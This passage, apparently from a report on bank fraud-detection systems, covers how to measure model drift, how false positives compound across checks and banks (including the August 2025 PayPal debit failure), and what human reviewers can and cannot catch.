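With too few checks, the system lacked the evidence to automate and sent more payments to staff, while too many checks took up the time that automation was supposed to save. A bank would need a huge staff to review 23% of its payments, so that figure is less useful than the finding that cost is lowest at some level of checking between these extremes, which a bank can look for in its own operations.

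The simulation also suggests that automatic blocking is much harder to justify than automatic approval. Deng required that no more than 5% of blocked payments be genuine. In the online purchases and in a second dataset of card payments, the system never gathered enough evidence to block any payment automatically. It gathered enough only in a set of bitcoin transactions, where fraud was far more common. The 5% limit is strict compared with the earlier base-rate example, where 86% of the stopped payments were genuine. A bank could reasonably accept a higher share of genuine payments among short holds than among freezes.

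The most direct remedy is to let through a small random sample of the payments that the system would have blocked. If the bank releases 1% of them, it counts each one as 100 payments in the training data to represent those it still blocked. The outcomes are better evidence than an investigator's opinion, but the bank knowingly lets some fraud through to get them.

The system in the base-rate example stopped 5,795 payments out of a million, of which 800 were fraudulent. If the bank handles a million payments a day and releases 1% of those it stops, it lets through about 58 payments a day, including 8 frauds. At £900 per fraud, this costs about £216,000 over 30 days. The bank then has outcomes for 1,740 payments and can estimate, to within about 1.6 percentage points, the share of its stops that are correct. These figures are calculated and don't come from a bank's trial.

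The bank could release only payments below £100. If the average fraud among them is £60, the monthly cost falls to about £14,000. But the sample would then contain no evidence about £4,800 transfers, so the bank would still have to rely on staff investigating held payments of that size. The bank should fully refund every fraud it releases, whatever limit it sets and whether or not the law requires a refund, because the customer didn't agree to take part in an experiment.

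### What a drift statistic can miss

Because labels arrive late, banks also look for changes in the payments themselves or in their scores. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts payments into bands and compares the share in each band now with the share when the bank tested the system:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here, e is the share expected from the test, a is the actual share now, and the sum runs over all the bands. The index is zero if nothing has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means it has changed a lot.

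Take the three score bands in which Anna's bank approves, checks or holds a payment:

| Score | Share when tested | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 90% | 85% | 0.003 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 8% | 12% | 0.016 |
| Above 0.8 | 2% | 3% | 0.004 |

The bank now holds 50% more payments than before, which is 10,000 more a day if it handles a million payments daily. Yet the PSI is 0.023, which counts as stable under the rule of thumb. The PSI is low because so few payments are in the top band, although that band matters most to customers.

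The PSI misses concept drift if the scores stay the same. Fraud among the payments scoring below 0.5 could double because scammers have learned what a safe payment looks like, and the PSI would still be zero. Other methods that don't use labels have the same limitation. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites earlier research showing that such methods can detect only changes in the inputs, so they find concept drift only when the inputs happen to change at the same time.

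Statistical tests can also raise far too many alarms, because with millions of payments even a trivial change will be statistically significant. The same paper describes a study of supply-chain models in use, where every test for a change in the data gave a highly significant result but none of the changes mattered in practice.

Engineers have tried to learn more from unlabelled data. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), by Tan, Shih and Yang of American Express, uses statistical process control, a manufacturing method that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. Another method estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If the model approves 1,000 payments and gives each a 1% chance of fraud, the method estimates that it has missed 10 frauds. The bank most needs an accurate estimate when fraudsters adapt, but that is when those probabilities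 become wrong. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, the method then typically overestimates how well the model is doing.

### A simulated drift that totals do not reveal

Totals can also stay the same while the burden moves from one group of customers to another. In the simulation by Aldridge and Krawciw mentioned earlier, retraining causes this shift.

One experiment used 500 generated batches of 1,000 payments. In the experiment, 30% of payments came from a group, such as customers in a particular area, that stood in for people who share a protected characteristic. Membership in the group was unrelated to fraud, but at batch 300 the model was retrained to treat it as a warning sign. This raised members' estimated odds of fraud, relative to everyone else's, to about 3.3 times what they should have been.

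| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments declined, in the group | 11% | 25% |
| Genuine payments declined, everyone else | 11% | 5% |
| All payments declined | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Fraud loss per payment | 0.023 | 0.024 |

The overall decline rate in the simulation stayed flat because Aldridge and Krawciw reset the threshold after the retraining to keep it there, which they describe as standard practice. A bank that resets its threshold this way removes one of the signs that something has gone wrong.

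Their proposed alarm looks at how confident the model was when it made a mistake. As before, a false decline costs 0.1 and a missed fraud costs 1, so the system declines a payment when its estimated probability of fraud, p, is above 9.1%. For each payment they calculate two quantities:

- The loss, ℓ, is 0.1 for a false decline, 1 for a missed fraud and 0 for a correct decision.
- The cost-decision covariance term, C, is also 0 for a correct decision. For a wrong one, it is the gap between the cost of declining that the model predicted and the cost that turned out to be true. This works out at 1.1 × p for a false decline and 1.1 × (1 − p) for a missed fraud.

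The statistic is the total loss divided by the total covariance term:

ρ = Σℓ / ΣC

If the system declines a genuine payment after estimating a 10% chance of fraud, the decision was a close call. The loss is 0.1, C is 0.11 and the ratio ρ for that payment is 0.91. If the system estimated 40%, the loss is still 0.1, but C rises to 0.44 and ρ falls to 0.23. A falling ρ means that the system is more confident in its mistakes, even if the total loss from them does not rise.

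Aldridge and Krawciw calculated ρ over the latest 20 batches and set the alarm at three standard deviations below its normal level. After the retraining, ρ fell from 0.769 to 0.745 and set off the alarm after 13 batches. The total loss, which they call regret, rose by only 3% and never triggered an alarm, and neither did the overall decline rate or the fraud loss. Once the alarm had gone off, calculating ρ for each group separately would have shown which group was affected, because ρ fell from 0.77 to 0.58 in that group.

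The 13-batch figure comes from a single run. Over 30 runs with the same settings, the alarm always went off, after about 18 batches on average. It was less reliable for a smaller shift, in which retraining multiplied the group's relative odds by about 2.2. It caught 83% of those cases, after an average of 65 batches. With the alarm set at four standard deviations, it caught only 43%. All the runs used synthetic payments and one sudden change, so they don't show how well the alarm would detect a bias that grew slowly over a year.

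A bigger obstacle is that ρ needs labels for declined payments, which a real bank usually lacks. Aldridge and Krawciw say the alarm would have to wait for chargebacks, the refunds that follow when a cardholder disputes a payment. But a payment the bank declined can't produce a chargeback. If the bank had labels only for the payments it approved, every mistake it knew about would be a missed fraud, and the ratio for those always lies between 0.91 and 1. The statistic would barely move, however many members of the group the system was wrongly declining.

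In the simulation, each calculation of ρ used about 2,500 declined payments, all with known labels. The bank that releases 58 of its stopped payments a day would need about six weeks to collect that many, and would then have to wait for customers to report fraud.

Counting declines in the affected group would have been much simpler and would have caught the problem faster, without any labels. Declines rose from fewer than 40 per batch to more than 70. I would start with these counts, but ρ is still useful because it can raise an alarm about a group that nobody thought to watch, and a bank may not know its customers' ethnicity or whether they recently migrated.

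### How fast do real fraud models drift?

There is little public evidence on how the performance of banks' fraud models changes over time. Tan and colleagues at a card company have worked on detecting drift, which suggests that it happens, but they don't say how quickly any particular fraud model gets worse. British scam losses shifted towards international payments after the refund rules began, which is consistent with fraudsters adapting but doesn't measure how any bank's model performed.

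Deng's datasets give some idea of how fraud rates change over time, because they contain real transactions in chronological order. Among the online purchases, 2.8% were fraudulent in the first six weeks, 4.3% in the next four and 3.7% in the 16 weeks after that. A model trained on the first six weeks would therefore have had too low a base rate for the remaining 20. However, the purchase data comes from a competition and may not be typical of all the company's transactions.

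The old model remained usable as fraud increased. Deng trained it once, on the first six weeks, and tested one policy that also kept its thresholds fixed for the final 16 weeks. Of the payments this policy approved automatically, 1.3% were fraudulent, below the 2% limit, and the daily rate exceeded the limit on about 4% of days. The system that kept updating its thresholds did no better, at 1.4% and 6%. In the bitcoin data, the fixed policy came much closer to the limit, averaging just under 2% and exceeding it in a fifth of the periods.

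Drift can be slow, and frequent retraining doesn't always improve a model, because each retraining can introduce a fault of the kind Aldridge and Krawciw simulated. If a model still performs well on cases old enough for their labels to have arrived, leaving it alone may be safer than retraining it every week.

Banks can miss large changes too. For two months in 2020, a fault stopped Bank of America's fraud filter from freezing accounts. A daily count of each action the system takes is easy to produce and could reveal such a fault within days, so advanced statistics should not be necessary.

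### Drift in language-model agents

Language-model agents can drift in ways that older fraud models can't. Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes three explanations. First, the text an agent works from fills up with old material that distracts it from the current case. Second, the specialised inputs it receives differ more and more from its training data. Third, its earlier outputs become inputs, so small errors build on each other. Rath reports that agents doing financial analysis drifted faster than those doing general office work, and attributes this to the specialised language of finance.

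How much of this applies to a decision agent depends on what it keeps between payments. If it keeps nothing, old material can't accumulate and its previous answers can't influence it. But suppose the agent writes "possible mule account" (an account that passes on stolen money) in a payee's file. When the next payment arrives, it reads the note, holds the payment and adds a second note. After five payments, the file contains five warnings based on one guess. The bank can prevent this by recording the evidence behind each note and not letting the agent count its own conclusions as evidence.

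*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tests how well financial agents keep to their instructions over long periods. It places them in an artificial market, where the true value of the assets is known to the researchers, and measures which market conditions make them depart from their assigned investor profiles. The test doesn't directly measure how consistently agents follow a fraud policy when deciding whether to hold payments or freeze accounts. A similar test for those decisions could give an agent thousands of artificial payments and check whether it treats the last hundred the same way as the first hundred.

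Banks can also monitor what an agent does on its way to a decision. *MI9*, by Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked in model risk management at Barclays but write in their own name, compares an agent's recent pattern of actions with its normal pattern for the same goal. Suppose the agent normally asks the customer a question in 40% of cases involving a new payee, but in only 15% after a supplier's update. The bank would see the change within hours, without any fraud labels. A separate baseline for each goal matters because an agent investigating a stolen password should behave differently from one investigating a scam.

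This kind of monitoring can't show whether the new behaviour is better or worse. The agent may have found a faster way to recognise genuine payments, or it may have stopped asking the question that exposes scams. There is also no good evidence yet on how well such monitoring detects drift. Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.81% for their framework, but that figure covers rule violations in general, in 1,033 artificial scenarios. Language models from the same family wrote the scenarios and judged the results.

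### When to approve the system again

Many banks review their models on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year. An annual review in January would not catch a supplier's February update for another eleven months. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that one-off validation and periodic review can't keep up with generative and agentic AI, and that these systems need continuous oversight.

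Han proposes instead that the bank approve the agent's authority again whenever there is a material change in the model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence the bank keeps about their decisions. Aldridge and Krawciw want the cost matrix reviewed at every retraining, and they want the bank to record which version of a supplier's model produced each output. Without that record, a bank may attribute a change in the outputs to fraudsters when the supplier's new version caused it.

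American supervisors leave the timing of model validation to banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It says the timing and frequency of validation vary with, among other things, how often and how much a model changes. The agencies also expect banks to keep monitoring models, including those they buy. But the guidance isn't binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

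It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. An American bank in the same position as Anna's would therefore have guidance for the model that produced the 0.71 score but not for the agent that read it. The agencies still expect the bank to work out suitable controls on its own. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including agentic ones.

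Requiring approval when the system changes also has weaknesses. Fraudsters can adapt while the system stays the same, and that doesn't trigger a review. A bank might also stop making useful changes if each one needs a month of review, and fraudsters would benefit from the delay. Someone also has to decide which changes are material, which is hard because a one-word edit to an agent's instructions may do nothing or may double the number of holds.

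A workable rule would judge changes by their effect on decisions. After every edit or update, however small, the bank would rerun its stored payments through the system. The change could go ahead if almost every decision stayed the same. People outside the team that made the change would have to approve it if more than a set share of decisions changed, or if holds rose sharply for one group. The bank would keep a scheduled review to catch slow changes that never trigger the rule. It would need to compare individual decisions as well as average scores. If 1,000 payments have scores spread evenly across the 0.01 below the threshold, raising every score by 0.0092 would stop about 920 of them while hardly moving the average.

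Suppliers can defeat this rule by changing a model without notice. The bank's contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice and to keep the old version available while the bank runs its tests. If the supplier won't agree, the bank can at least run the stored payments through the model every day.

Deng offers another approach, in which permission to automate expires as the evidence for it ages. The bank takes the highest fraud rate consistent with its random checks, adds an allowance for how much the rate could have risen since, and automates only if the total is within its limit. In one example, staff had checked 6,643 low-scoring payments and found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 1.906%, against a limit of 2%. The checks were 15 days old on average, so the bank could keep automating only if it could assume that fraud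 was rising by no more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. For the online purchases, the system could automate 84% of payments if the bank assumed no change, 53% if it allowed for a rise of 0.02 points a day, and only 5% at 0.05 points. In a separate test, a bank that allowed for only half of the true change could wrongly authorise an unsafe system up to 61% of the time, compared with 4% when the allowance was right. Deng found that the past data was too sparse to show what the allowance should be, so a bank's managers would have to set it as a matter of policy and defend it.

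## How false positives spread

False positives can add up along a bank's chain of checks. A mistaken freeze can also make an innocent customer look more suspicious, and a shared signal can spread an error to many banks at once. The calculations below use invented figures unless a source is named. The main real case, the failure of PayPal's fraud filter in August 2025, involved conventional software rather than decision agents.

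### Inside one bank's chain of checks

A payment usually goes through several checks, often from different suppliers. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a typical chain: one supplier verifies the customer's identity, another recognises the device, a third stage screens for sanctions, a model produces a fraud score, and a last stage combines the results into a decision.

Suppose a bank runs five checks, each of which wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine payments, and stops any payment with at least one flag. If the checks err independently, 0.995⁵, or about 97.5%, of genuine payments pass all five. The bank therefore stops about 2.5% of genuine payments, even though the supplier of each check can truthfully report a false positive rate of 0.5%.

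The bank could instead wait for two flags. The table compares the rules for a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, assuming each check also catches 40% of frauds independently.

| Rule | Frauds stopped | Genuine payments stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at one flag | 922 | About 24,700 | 3.6% |
| Stop at two flags | 663 | About 250 | 73% |

Stopping a payment only after two flags, rather than one, lets through 259 more frauds but avoids stopping about 24,500 genuine payments. The two-flag rule is cheaper unless a missed fraud costs more than about 95 times as much as a wrongful stop.

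But real checks are rarely independent. If Anna takes a new phone on holiday, the device check, the location check and the behaviour check may all flag her payment for the same underlying reason. The two-flag rule then protects her much less than the table suggests.

A decision agent can make the same mistake when it weighs evidence. With the figures above, one flag raises the probability of fraud from 0.1% to about 7%, and a second, independent flag raises it to about 86%. If the second flag is also based only on the phone being new, the probability should stay at about 7%. An agent that reads "three systems flagged this payment" may treat the flags as three independent pieces of evidence even when they all rest on the same fact. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the agent the fact behind each flag and having ordinary code group the flags that rest on the same fact.

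Aldridge and Krawciw want banks to sample the identity result, the device result, the fraud score and the final decision together, and to make one named person responsible for the whole chain. That person would see the 2.5%, which doesn't appear in any supplier's report.

### Around one customer

A wrongful freeze changes how a customer behaves. Anna may log in six times in an hour and mistype a code, while her direct debits fail. Once the bank releases her account, she may move her savings to another bank or repay a friend who lent her money for food. A fraud model may have learned to associate repeated logins, failed payments and a large transfer to a new payee with fraud.

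Suppose the model has learned that these signs are three, two and four times as common in fraud as in genuine use. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds of fraud by 24, which raises Anna's probability of fraud from 0.1% to about 2.3%. That is above the 2% at which the bank in the earlier cost example would hold a payment, so the first mistake would lead the bank to hold a genuine payment.

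The model learned those ratios mostly from customers whose accounts worked normally. Nearly everyone who has just lost access to their money logs in repeatedly, so these logins are weak evidence of fraud. The bank can correct for this by recording when each freeze began and ended and leaving out any failed payment that the freeze caused. It shouldn't ignore everything else Anna does afterwards, because a thief in control of the account would also react to a freeze. It would do better to compare her activity with that of other customers whose accounts it recently unfroze.

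Other companies can't make this correction, because they see only the missed payment. A lender may lower Anna's credit score, and a shop may cancel her order. When Anna then applies for an account elsewhere, the new bank may see a customer with recent arrears and no explanation for them.

### From one bank to many

Banks also share suspicions directly through fraud consortiums, in which several institutions pool fraud data or risk signals, such as lists of suspect accounts or records of devices seen in past frauds. Banks outside a consortium may still get their fraud scores from the same supplier as other banks.

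Aldridge and Krawciw model this dependence with an equation for each bank's error in a given period:

d = μ + βF + √(1 − β²) × e

Here, d measures the bank's errors, such as how many genuine payments it declines, and μ is the normal level of d. F is the shared signal, which is the same for every bank, and e stands for influences that affect only that bank. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how heavily the bank relies on the shared signal.

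Relying more on the shared signal makes a bank's errors more like other banks' errors but no more variable, because the variance of d is β² + (1 − β²), which is always 1. Two banks have only the βF part in common, so the correlation between their errors is β².

Suppose each bank has a 5% chance of an error spike in any month, meaning that d goes above some harmful level. In this model, the chance that two banks have a spike in the same month depends on β:

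| β | Correlation, β² | Both banks have a spike | Chance of a spike at the second bank if the first has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 100% |

Each bank's own risk is 5% in every row, so a bank that looks only at its own records can't tell which row it is in. The last column matters most to customers. If Anna's main bank wrongly stops her payments, she can use an account elsewhere, unless the second bank is wrong about her for the same reason.

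The model does not show how strong the dependence between real banks is. Aldridge and Krawciw's best-known figures, a joint risk that rises from 39.2% in calm conditions to 79.3% under stress, come from a trading example with two simulated investment agents, not from measurements of a fraud system. They chose these percentages as targets and solved for the β values that produce them, about 0.46 and 0.90.

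Most of the rise comes from the chance of a loss that Aldridge and Krawciw set for each agent, which is 60% in calm conditions and 85% under stress. With those chances, two independent agents would both have a loss 36% of the time in calm conditions and about 72% of the time under stress. The shared signal adds roughly 3 points in calm conditions and 7 under stress.

They argue that β is probably higher for fraud systems than for trading because banks join consortia in order to rely on common data, a few suppliers dominate fraud scoring, and a large data breach affects every member's signals at the same time. Kurshan and colleagues also describe finance as heavily dependent on models from a limited set of suppliers. These are good reasons to expect some dependence, but they don't quantify it. Two banks can also use the same score differently. One may decline a payment because of it, while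 the other only asks a question.

### PayPal's failed filter in August 2025

The best-documented case of many banks stopping payments for the same reason began outside the banks. PayPal often collects German shoppers' payments from their bank accounts by direct debit. PayPal sends the debit requests, so the shoppers' banks rely partly on it to remove false ones first.

In late August 2025, the software that checked debits failed. KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026) puts the failure between Friday evening and Monday morning. It doesn't name the company, but the incident it describes matches PayPal's. Unchecked debits went to the banks, some for several hundred million euros each.

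Banks began blocking PayPal's debits on Monday 25 August. BayernLB, Helaba and DZ Bank were reportedly among them, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*. The Association of German Banks said its members reacted in various ways, according to Meyer in The Register, while the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that some stopped everything from PayPal.

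The value of the blocked payments is uncertain. According to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, Süddeutsche Zeitung put the total at more than €10 billion without specifying its sources, while a banking source told Reuters it was between hundreds of millions and billions. KPMG also gives a figure of more than €10 billion, but for the unchecked debits that reached the banks, and the banks may not have blocked all of them.

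Savings bank customers noticed the disruption for a few hours on the Monday, according to the savings banks' association's statement in stol.it's *Panne bei PayPal*. But banks were still rejecting some debits up to 27 August, and PayPal was still correcting customers' balances more than a week after the blocks, as heise online's *Paypal disruptions* reports. PayPal eventually blamed a "human programming error" in an update.

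The event shows errors spreading between institutions. A supplier's faulty update gave many banks the same bad data, and several blocked good payments along with bad ones in response. However, the update was to a payment company's filter, not to a fraud score that banks had bought, and no shared fraud marker was involved. The first error was also a false negative, since PayPal let through debits it should have caught. None of these accounts gives the number of legitimate debits that the banks blocked, so the €10 billion can't be treated as a total of false positives.

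The banks had good reason to act but few ways to do so selectively. KPMG says their monitoring looked for unusual amounts and customer behaviour and was not set up to recognise a large number of faulty debits from one large sender. The banks lacked adequate rules for a sudden rise in volume from a single sender or for implausible amounts in consumer debits, and mostly didn't review alerts at weekends.

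With such rules, a bank could have rejected a €200 million debit from a shopper's account and treated a €40 one differently. European customers can generally have a direct debit refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason. Letting small debits through and refunding the false ones might therefore have done less harm than blocking them all, provided the bank could recover the money from PayPal.

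The blocks also caused errors in individual customers' accounts. When a bank rejected a genuine debit, the customer's PayPal account could show a shortfall, as if the customer had failed to pay. PayPal then sent notices about the missing money, and some customers couldn't use their accounts normally until it had checked their cases. According to heise online's *Paypal problems still not over*, PayPal told customers that they didn't need to do anything and shouldn't phone, because the lines were busy. PayPal said that fewer than 5% of its roughly 30 million German users were affected, which could mean up to 1.5 million people.

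Merchants were affected too. The retailer Otto suspended payments through PayPal, which handles almost 30% of German online sales, according to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*. Helaba, which processes payments for the savings banks, checked some payments by hand to avoid booking them twice, which was slow because there were so many.

PayPal later credited each affected customer with €10, at a cost of up to €15 million, according to heise online. The disruption cost the company more in transaction margin. In PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief said the disruption had reduced the margin's growth by 1.5 percentage points, largely because of provisions for losses. Excluding interest, the margin still grew by 7%.

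### What banks gain by sharing

Shared data can catch fraud that no sending bank could see alone. Suppose the nine-day-old account in Anna's case had received its four large transfers from four different banks. Each of those banks would have seen one customer paying one new payee, which is ordinary. Only the receiving bank or a consortium could have seen the pattern. Shared data might also protect innocent customers, for example by showing that a payee new to Anna has taken payments from hundreds of customers at other banks for years without complaint.

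Aldridge and Krawciw accept that banks join consortia because sharing improves detection, but they do not say by how much. A bank can estimate its own improvement by rerunning detection on stored payments without the shared signal and counting the frauds it would have missed.

It can then compare that gain with the cost of occasional joint errors. The system in the base-rate example caught 800 of 1,000 frauds in a million payments and wrongly stopped 4,995 genuine ones. Suppose consortium data raises the number of frauds caught to 900, but in 5% of months a faulty signal triples the wrongful stops. If a missed fraud costs 1 unit and a wrongful stop costs 0.1, sharing saves 100 units per million payments and the extra wrongful stops cost about 50 on average, so sharing is clearly worth it. If a wrongful stop costs 0.2, the extra stops cost about 100 units and cancel the gain.

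A wrongful stop is likely to do more harm during a joint error, because a customer whom every bank has blocked can't use another account. An estimate based on ordinary false positives would therefore make sharing look better than it is. This is a reason to limit what a bank does with a shared flag rather than to stop sharing. In particular, a bank shouldn't freeze an account because of a shared flag it hasn't checked.

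### Keeping a wrong flag from spreading

Banks can mistake each other's flags for new evidence, just as an agent can with its own notes. For example, Bank A might wrongly flag a roofer's account as a possible mule account. If Bank B holds a payment because of that flag and reports its own suspicion, Bank A may take the report as confirmation.

A source tag on each flag would prevent this. The tag would record which institution first raised the flag, the date, the evidence, and whether anyone had confirmed it. Bank B's report would then refer to Bank A's, and an agent at either bank would count one observation instead of two. Banks should also share the underlying facts, such as "four transfers from new payers in one day", because another agent can't check a conclusion alone.

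Flags also need expiry dates. If a consortium adds 10,000 wrong flags a month and never removes them, it will have 600,000 after five years. If every flag expires after six months, there will never be more than about 60,000. Fraudsters can wait for a flag to expire, so a confirmed mule account should stay on the list longer than a suspected one. A flag on a phone number should expire quickly because phone companies reassign numbers. A bank should be able to renew a flag only with new evidence, since otherwise Bank B's copy of the flag could keep the roofer on the list indefinitely.

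An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts, but it doesn't help the roofer this week. Bank A also has to withdraw the flag, the consortium has to tell every bank that received it, and those banks have to review any payment they are still holding because of it. Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to inform the recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But it is hard to decide what counts as incorrect, because "Bank A suspected this account in March" remains true even if the suspicion was mistaken. Consortium rules should require banks to withdraw a flag when the suspicion turns out to be unfounded, and set a deadline in hours. PayPal knew within days what had gone wrong, yet customers were still receiving false shortfall notices the following week.

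Staggered updates reduce the number of banks that receive a faulty score. Suppose a supplier serves 20 banks, each with a million payments a day, and a bad update causes 10,000 extra wrongful stops a day at each one. If the supplier updates every bank at once and takes two days to notice, there are 400,000 extra wrongful stops. If it starts with one bank and takes just as long to notice, there are 20,000. The supplier could reduce the number further by first running the new version alongside the old one without letting it affect decisions. When an update responds to a new attack, staggering leaves the last banks to receive it exposed for longest. The supplier could then release a narrow rule against that attack to all the banks and hold back the rest of the update.

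Using different suppliers can help for the same reason, and Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied components for robustness. But two suppliers that train their models on the same consortium's data may make the same mistakes. KPMG recommends duplicating critical controls so that a backup takes over when one fails. Unlike a second check that runs on every payment, such a backup doesn't add false positives in normal operation.

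A bank cannot tell from any of this how many other banks depend on the same signal. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that each bank report which consortia and scoring suppliers its agents use, and roughly how much weight the shared signals have in its decisions. That weight is harder to measure for a decision agent than for an ordinary model, because the agent's language model has no fixed weight for a piece of evidence. The bank could instead rerun stored payments without the shared signal and report how many decisions change. A supervisor who collected this figure from 30 banks could see, for example, that one supplier's mistake might stop payments at 20 of them.

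Existing arrangements partly address this. The Financial Stability Board includes supply chains and concentration among the third-party risks that firms should manage, but its proposed practices are not binding. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. Mondaq's *BaFin publishes its 2026 risks in focus* says that the German regulator BaFin, the central hub for these reports since January 2025, now receives notably more than under the earlier payment rules. These reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run their own monitoring agents on anonymised data from many institutions, which could reveal a simultaneous jump in declines as it happens.

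Supervisors would also have to share what they learn across borders. Most of the disruption from PayPal's failure was in Germany, but the regulator responsible for PayPal is in Luxembourg, where its European business is based. BaFin, the German regulator, told heise online that it was in close contact with the institutions. The Luxembourg regulator said it had seen no major disruption that required it to intervene.

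## What human review can and cannot catch

Banks rely on staff to catch software errors, preferably before they affect other banks. How many errors staff catch depends on when they review a case, how many cases they have and how much they trust the system. Most experiments on this come from medicine, lending and the courts, and few involve people who review fraud alerts. The workload figures below are invented.

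### When a person looks

Suppose a decision agent concludes at 9:31 p.m. that a stranger controls Anna's account and that the account should be frozen. The bank could make the agent wait for a reviewer's approval. If the agent is wrong and the reviewer notices, Anna can keep using her money. The bank could instead let the agent freeze the account immediately and have a reviewer check it at 10:15, so that a mistake locks Anna out for 44 minutes. If nobody looks until Monday, she may be locked out all weekend. Or the bank could skip reviewing individual freezes and only monitor how many the agent imposes each day.

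In its draft guidance of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) used "human-in-the-loop" to mean that a person approves every decision, "human-on-the-loop" to mean that a person intervenes occasionally, and "human-in-command" to mean that a person decides how much autonomy the agent has and watches its overall effect.

| Form of review | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
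| Approval before the action | A wrongful freeze, before the customer feels it | Fraud that the agent approved without asking anyone |
| Review soon afterwards | A wrongful hold or freeze, after some harm | A scam payment that has already left |
| Monitoring of totals | A fault that doubles the number of holds | One customer's wrongful freeze |

Reviewing actions afterwards suits only those that the bank can undo. A reviewer can lift Anna's freeze at 10:15, but if the agent sent £4,800 to a fraudster at 9:31, the money has probably gone.

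Staff who see only flagged payments also can't find missed frauds, so the random checks described earlier include approved payments. The FSB's draft lists common misconceptions about AI, including the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight.

### How many reviewers a bank needs

A bank that handles 10 million payments a day and flags 0.3% of them has 30,000 cases to review. At six minutes each, the reviews take 3,000 hours, which is a day's work for 400 people working 7.5 hours each. Payments arrive seven days a week and staff work five, so the bank needs to employ about 560 reviewers before allowing for holidays and sickness. The cases also arrive unevenly. If a tenth of them come between six and seven in the evening, the bank needs 300 reviewers working during that hour to keep up.

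The easiest way to reduce the number of reviewers is to shorten each review. At two minutes a case, the bank would need 133 reviewers for the same queue. But two minutes may only be long enough to read the agent's summary, while six might let a reviewer check the summary against the payment history. The bank could report that a person reviewed every case with either time limit.

### Trusting the system too much or too little

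Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, which researchers first studied in settings such as aviation. People overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or they act on a warning that is wrong. A fraud reviewer makes the first mistake if she ignores an odd payment because its fraud score is low, and the second if she keeps a legitimate payment to a roofer on hold because its score is high.

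The opposite error is unwarranted distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A reviewer who has released forty genuine payments in a row may release the forty-first, a scam, without reading it. People can also stop trusting a system after a single bad recommendation.

Some of the most striking evidence of automation bias comes from breast screening. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with the help of AI suggestions, 12 of which, out of 40, the researchers had deliberately made wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports the results:

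| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still misjudged more than half of the cases that the AI got wrong. In earlier research, incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers that they found when working unaided. Advice from people can have the same effect. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people, labelled some of it as AI advice, and found that bad advice made them less accurate whichever label it carried. A bank would therefore still have the problem if a junior analyst wrote the recommendations.

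Experiments on predicting reoffending gave much milder results. In a 2019 study described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 study, people who saw the advice predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. Several later studies found that people often overrode AI recommendations. Allowing people to overrule the system therefore does not guarantee better decisions, because some overrides replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

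### Recent experiments, and how well they transfer to fraud

The largest experiment with bank staff was about lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each banker chose twelve times which of two applicants to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier received a small loan in an experimental game and decided how much to repay, so the researchers could pay the bankers according to how well they chose.

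Some participants decided alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one.

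Overseers may have followed the two models equally because they trusted both too much or because they paid little attention to either. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed the two kinds of advice equally and concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. Both accounts can be true, since overseers could have followed both models equally often but rarely. A warning about bias made no difference, which should concern a fraud team. If retraining led a fraud model to hold more payments from one group, reviewers might not correct for it even if the bank told them.

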